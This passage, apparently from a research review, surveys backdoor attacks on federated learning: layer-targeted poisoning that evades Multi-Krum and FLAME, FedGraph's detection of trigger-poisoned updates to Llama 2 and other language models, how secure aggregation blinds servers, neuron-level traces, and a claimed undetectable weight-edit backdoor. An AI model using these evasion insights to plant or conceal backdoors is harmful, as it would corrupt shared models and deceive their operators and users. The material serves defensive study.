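This difference fits several earlier results. Edited embedding rows passed norm clipping, while the median blocked the false claim that clients inserted directly with R-ROME. Tight clipping stopped the basic version of Chain of Bit-Flips, though, because a single flip can change a weight by almost 1. But ShadeEdit got past the median, as did an edited embedding row in one test with a single attacker among ten clients.

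Multi-Krum compares distances between whole updates. If the clients' ordinary changes in the example are unrelated, two honest updates are √2 (about 1.41) apart, and the malicious update is 1.5 from each honest one. That 6% gap is enough to identify the attacker when honest updates are all about equally far apart, but differences between honest updates can easily hide it when clients hold different kinds of data.

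### Updates that Multi-Krum and FLAME accept

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, measured how often servers accept malicious updates. Their attack mainly changes the few layers that matter most to the backdoor and keeps the rest of the model close to the honest average. It produces the altered layers by training on poisoned data rather than editing weights directly, but it still tests whether a server detects a change confined to part of a model.

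The tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and each round had one malicious participant and nine honest ones. The table gives the percentages of malicious and honest updates that the server accepted, in that order, for non-IID data. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images, and a small five-layer network classified pictures of clothing.

| Rule and network | Ordinary poisoning, malicious / honest | Changes in a few layers, malicious / honest |
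|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, VGG-19 | 10.1% / 43.3% | 91.0% / 34.3% |
| Multi-Krum, ResNet-18 | 3.0% / 44.1% | 93.0% / 34.1% |
| Multi-Krum, small network | 0% / 44.4% | 78.1% / 35.8% |
| FLAME, VGG-19 | 16.6% / 73.5% | 93.0% / 59.4% |
| FLAME, ResNet-18 | 5.6% / 74.9% | 93.0% / 59.4% |
| FLAME, small network | 0.3% / 66.8% | 100% / 55.7% |

Multi-Krum kept only four of the ten updates in each round, so it could accept at most 44% of the honest ones. Picking four at random would have accepted a malicious update 40% of the time. Multi-Krum did worse than chance against the layer attack, because an update built around the honest average looks more typical than most honest updates. Uniform (IID) data didn't help much. Multi-Krum still accepted between 68% and 99.5% of the malicious updates, and FLAME accepted at least 99%.

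Getting an update accepted isn't enough to create a backdoor. Zhuang and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the global model assigned to the target class. When they altered less important layers, FLAME accepted 98.5% of the updates, but the ASR was only 46% for ResNet-18 and 3% for VGG-19. When they altered the same number of important layers, the ASR was 90% and 84%.

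Multi-Krum worked better in some cases when the server applied it to each layer separately. ASR was then 52% for ResNet-18 and 64% for VGG-19 on non-IID data, but 87% and 95% on IID data. In ResNet-18, the final layer stood out clearly, but the altered convolutional layers did not. The study didn't test the coordinate-wise median, which handles each parameter separately.

In the same study, Zhuang and colleagues had a client insert a subnet into ResNet-18. The subnet survived plain averaging, with an ASR of 98% on IID data and 97% on non-IID data, whereas subnet replacement from a client often failed in the DABS experiments. DABS used VGG-16, where the signal has to pass through every layer. ResNet-18 has connections that skip layers, which might have preserved more of the signal, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Multi-Krum and FLAME both stopped the subnet, with ASR below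 5%. Inserting it changed about 3% of the model's weights, which made the update different enough from the honest ones for both rules to reject it.

### FedGraph looks for clients that resemble one another

*FedGraph* is a defence for federated tuning of language models. It assumes that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server compares every pair of adapter updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It then links the clients in each pair that scores above 0.8 to form a network.

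The server then measures how many links each client has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. It groups clients with similar measurements, requires the main group to contain more than half of the clients, and gives the outliers no weight in the average.

The tests used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The clients tuned versions of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with about seven billion parameters. All five attacks poisoned the training data, and none edited chosen weights. Malicious clients trained on doctored examples containing a trigger, such as an invented word, a phrase about the current year, or three words that had to appear together. They also multiplied their updates by 1.2.

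In the most detailed test, the attackers tried to make Llama 2 give insulting answers. *FedGraph* caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught 16% and excluded almost half of the honest ones. Under plain averaging, between 44% and 92% of triggered prompts got the kind of answer the attacker intended. With *FedGraph*, none did.

According to the abstract, ASR was consistently below 10%, but it reached 15% and 18% in two tests where the attackers wanted Llama 2 to refuse ordinary requests, and 21% in a test with dangerous requests. The models may also have been in poor condition. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 353 with FedGraph and above 250,000 under plain averaging. Even 353 is very high for a model of this size, equivalent to choosing among 353 equally likely tokens.

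A small edit might not make malicious updates similar enough for FedGraph to detect. Suppose two malicious clients submit the 25-weight edit from the earlier example, and their updates are otherwise unrelated. The cosine similarity is then 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, far below the threshold. To reach 0.8, the shared edit would need twice the norm of everything else in the update. The defence could catch a large edit that several clients share and miss a small one, but no one seems to have tested this.

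A lone attacker is also harder to catch, because no other malicious client resembles it. With one malicious client among ten, FedGraph detected only 30–40% of its updates and wrongly excluded 8–14% of honest ones. The missed updates mattered little for data poisoning, since three of the five attacks achieved nothing from a single client even under plain averaging, and the other two reached 13% and 37%. They could matter more for ShadeEdit, which can plant a statement from a single client among ten.

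### What secure aggregation hides

All these checks assume that the server can see each client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients add random numbers to their updates, which cancel out when the server sums them.

Suppose clients A, B and C want to change a weight by 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 13, and B and C choose 25. The clients then send:

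- A: 2 + 40 + 13 = 55
- B: 5 − 40 + 25 = −10
- C: −1 − 13 − 25 = −39

The server adds these and gets 6, the correct total, but it can't tell any one client's original value from any of the numbers it received. Real systems do this for every weight, with numbers drawn from a huge range and extra steps to handle clients that drop out partway.

The server can no longer calculate a median or trimmed mean, because those need each client's value. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FedGraph also fail in their usual form, since they compare updates with one another. The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client could ignore the request. Cryptographic methods can get round this, such as a proof that an update is within the norm limit or the encrypted version of FLAME, but they need more computation and communication.

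The server still receives the combined update. In the 25-weight example, edited weights change by about 0.011 on average, compared with 0.001 for the others, so the edit remains visible. But the server can't identify who sent it, or easily distinguish it from a change common to many honest clients' updates. Defenders are then left mainly with the finished model to inspect.

### Traces in a finished model

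In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that the backdoors left strong traces in individual neurons, even though many of the attacks were designed to be hard to notice in images or in the network's internal activity.

To find these traces, they compared each neuron's output for the same image with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference over a set of images. A few neurons in the backdoored models had much larger differences than the rest. For ten of the attacks, they showed that switching off those neurons could remove the backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

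A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison, so practical defences look for the same neurons indirectly. The table covers nine defences on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as defeated if its ASR fell below 60%. The last column shows DFBA because it was the only one of the 12 attacks that edited weights directly. In DFBA, the attacker directly calculates the weights for a path of single neurons.

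| Defence | What it does | Attacks defeated, out of 12 | DFBA's remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that are quiet on clean images, then fine-tunes | 5 | 0.03% |
| ANP | Disturbs weights to find neurons that activate a backdoor, then removes them | 11 | 9.6% |
| CLP | Uses the weights to find channels that could amplify a signal unusually strongly, then removes them | 10 | 9.6% |
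| RNP | Makes the model unlearn and relearn clean data, then removes the neurons this exposes | 11 | 0.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | 7 | 10.1% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes in a way that corrects unusually large weights | 12 | 5.2% |
| I-BAU | Finds small image changes that mislead the model and trains against them | 10 | 100% |
| FST | Fine-tunes while pushing the model's features away from their old values | 10 | 57.6% |
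| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 8 | 100% |

FT-SAM defeated every attack, probably because most backdoors rely on a few large weights. CLP is especially relevant to federated learning because it needs no data, and a server may have none. CLP defeated all but two of the attacks, including DFBA.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened DFBA's backdoor in this test, which is surprising because Cao and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% after fine-tuning on the same dataset. One possible reason for the difference is weight decay, which their proof doesn't cover.

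Attackers can also reduce the traces. Xu and colleagues designed an attack, Grond, that repeatedly weakens the most suspicious neurons during training so that the backdoor spreads across many others. With 5% of the training data poisoned, its ASR was at least 80% against all nine defences. But Grond requires control of the whole training process, which a federated client doesn't have.

### A claim that some edits are hard to detect

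In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a certain kind of weight edit, even with full access to the weights. In their attack, a supplier edits a trained image classifier and adds random noise to hide the change.

The claim depends on several assumptions, most importantly that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. The problem is to decide whether a set of random-looking lists of numbers is pure noise or varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few positions. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can do this when the hidden variation is weak enough, but nobody has proved it.

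Choudhary and colleagues also assume that the original classifier decides most inputs by a clear margin and that the added noise is too small to change those decisions. They compare the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise, rather than with the original. Their guarantee applies as the network's layers become very wide and gives no specific bound for a network of a given size.

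They tested three architectures on three datasets and scored three existing detectors by the difference between the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean ones flagged, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The average score was 0.12. The backdoors' average attack success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%, and in one case clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might reject that model without detecting the backdoor.

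The claim also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without detecting it. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the attack success rate from 61% to 22% for a ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but left it at 99% or more for two of the CIFAR-10 models. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that research should focus on removing backdoors without detecting them.

Both studies assume that a supplier hands over a finished model, and no published work seems to test either result on a model formed by averaging. Averaging could preserve or obscure the neuron traces that Xu and colleagues found. A trigger that changes the global model's answer must change some neurons' outputs, but training by honest clients might spread that effect over more neurons.

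The hardness result looks harder to transfer to federated training. A customer who receives one file from a supplier may have no reason to suspect slight noise in the weights. A server that sees individual updates can isolate the noise by subtracting the model it sent out. It might be unable to prove that the noise hides a backdoor, but it could still reject a client that returned noise no honest training would produce. It would lose that option under secure aggregation.

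### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Whether a server needs these defences depends partly on how many attackers it faces. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on poisoning assumed far too many. Experiments often made 20% or more of the clients malicious, which would mean compromising at least two million phones in a system of ten million. The researchers estimated that, realistically, at most 0.1% of clients would poison data and at most 0.01% would tamper with updates, which requires deeper access to the device. They found that simple defences protected federated learning well at these low shares.

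In the background model, the strength an edit can reach depends heavily on the attacker's share of the average round. If honest training removes 1% of the edit per round, an attacker with a 10% share can build it up to about 92% of its full strength. The limit falls to 50% at a share of 1%, 9% at 0.1%, and 1% at 0.01%. An attacker can multiply the update to compensate, but norm clipping then becomes effective.

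The table compares the attackers' shares in the main federated tests. The last column gives their average share of the participants in a round, which can differ from their share of all clients.

| Test | Clients | Malicious or compromised | Average share of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3BA, main tests | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| F3BA, larger test | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| DABS, subnet from a client | 100 | 1, present in every round | 10% |
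| Edited embedding rows, text classification | 100 | Set by how often an attacker appeared | 0.1–1% |
| Chain of Bit-Flips, main tests | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Chain of Bit-Flips, larger test | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| ShadeEdit | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, main tests | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| *FedGraph* | 10 | Up to 4 | Up to 40% |

Every share in the table is at least ten times the 0.01% estimate, and most are more than a hundred times as large. Some tests also guaranteed that an attacker took part. Zhuang and colleagues put exactly one malicious client in each round, whereas randomly selecting ten of their 100 clients would have left about a third of rounds with none. When they lowered the share to 2%, so that an attacker appeared every fifth round, the backdoor still worked under FLAME and Multi-Krum, but it failed at 1%. They attribute the failure to averaging cancelling out the occasional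 malicious update, which supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument.

But Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrated on attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, and a backdoor has a much narrower goal. Yoo and Kwak's edited embedding rows worked at a share of 0.1%, probably because honest clients hardly ever changed those rows, although the server's use of momentum may have helped. At a share of 0.01% under plain averaging, even an edit that never erodes would take about 7,000 rounds to reach half strength.

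The estimates for phones also don't apply to every federation. According to *FedGraph*, federated tuning of language models typically involves a few dozen to a few hundred institutions. One compromised member out of 50 is 2%, and if every member takes part in every round, the attacker never has to wait to be selected. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered tampering with updates unlikely among organisations, because professionals maintain their training software. Chain of Bit-Flips may be an exception, since the attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine, but so far it has worked only in simulation.

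An attacker might also register fake clients instead of infecting real devices. How many they could add depends on how strictly the operator checks new clients, so the number of genuine phones doesn't by itself limit the attacker's share.

Fenaux and colleagues reason that a defence which stops a very strong attacker should also stop weaker ones. That is a good reason to test defences against an attacker with a 20% or 40% share. But an attack that succeeds at those shares might achieve nothing against a network of phones, so the same reasoning doesn't justify treating it as a threat there.

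The dispute over shares matters least for attackers whose changes are not averaged with other participants' updates, such as a malicious server or the only participant holding one stage of a training pipeline.
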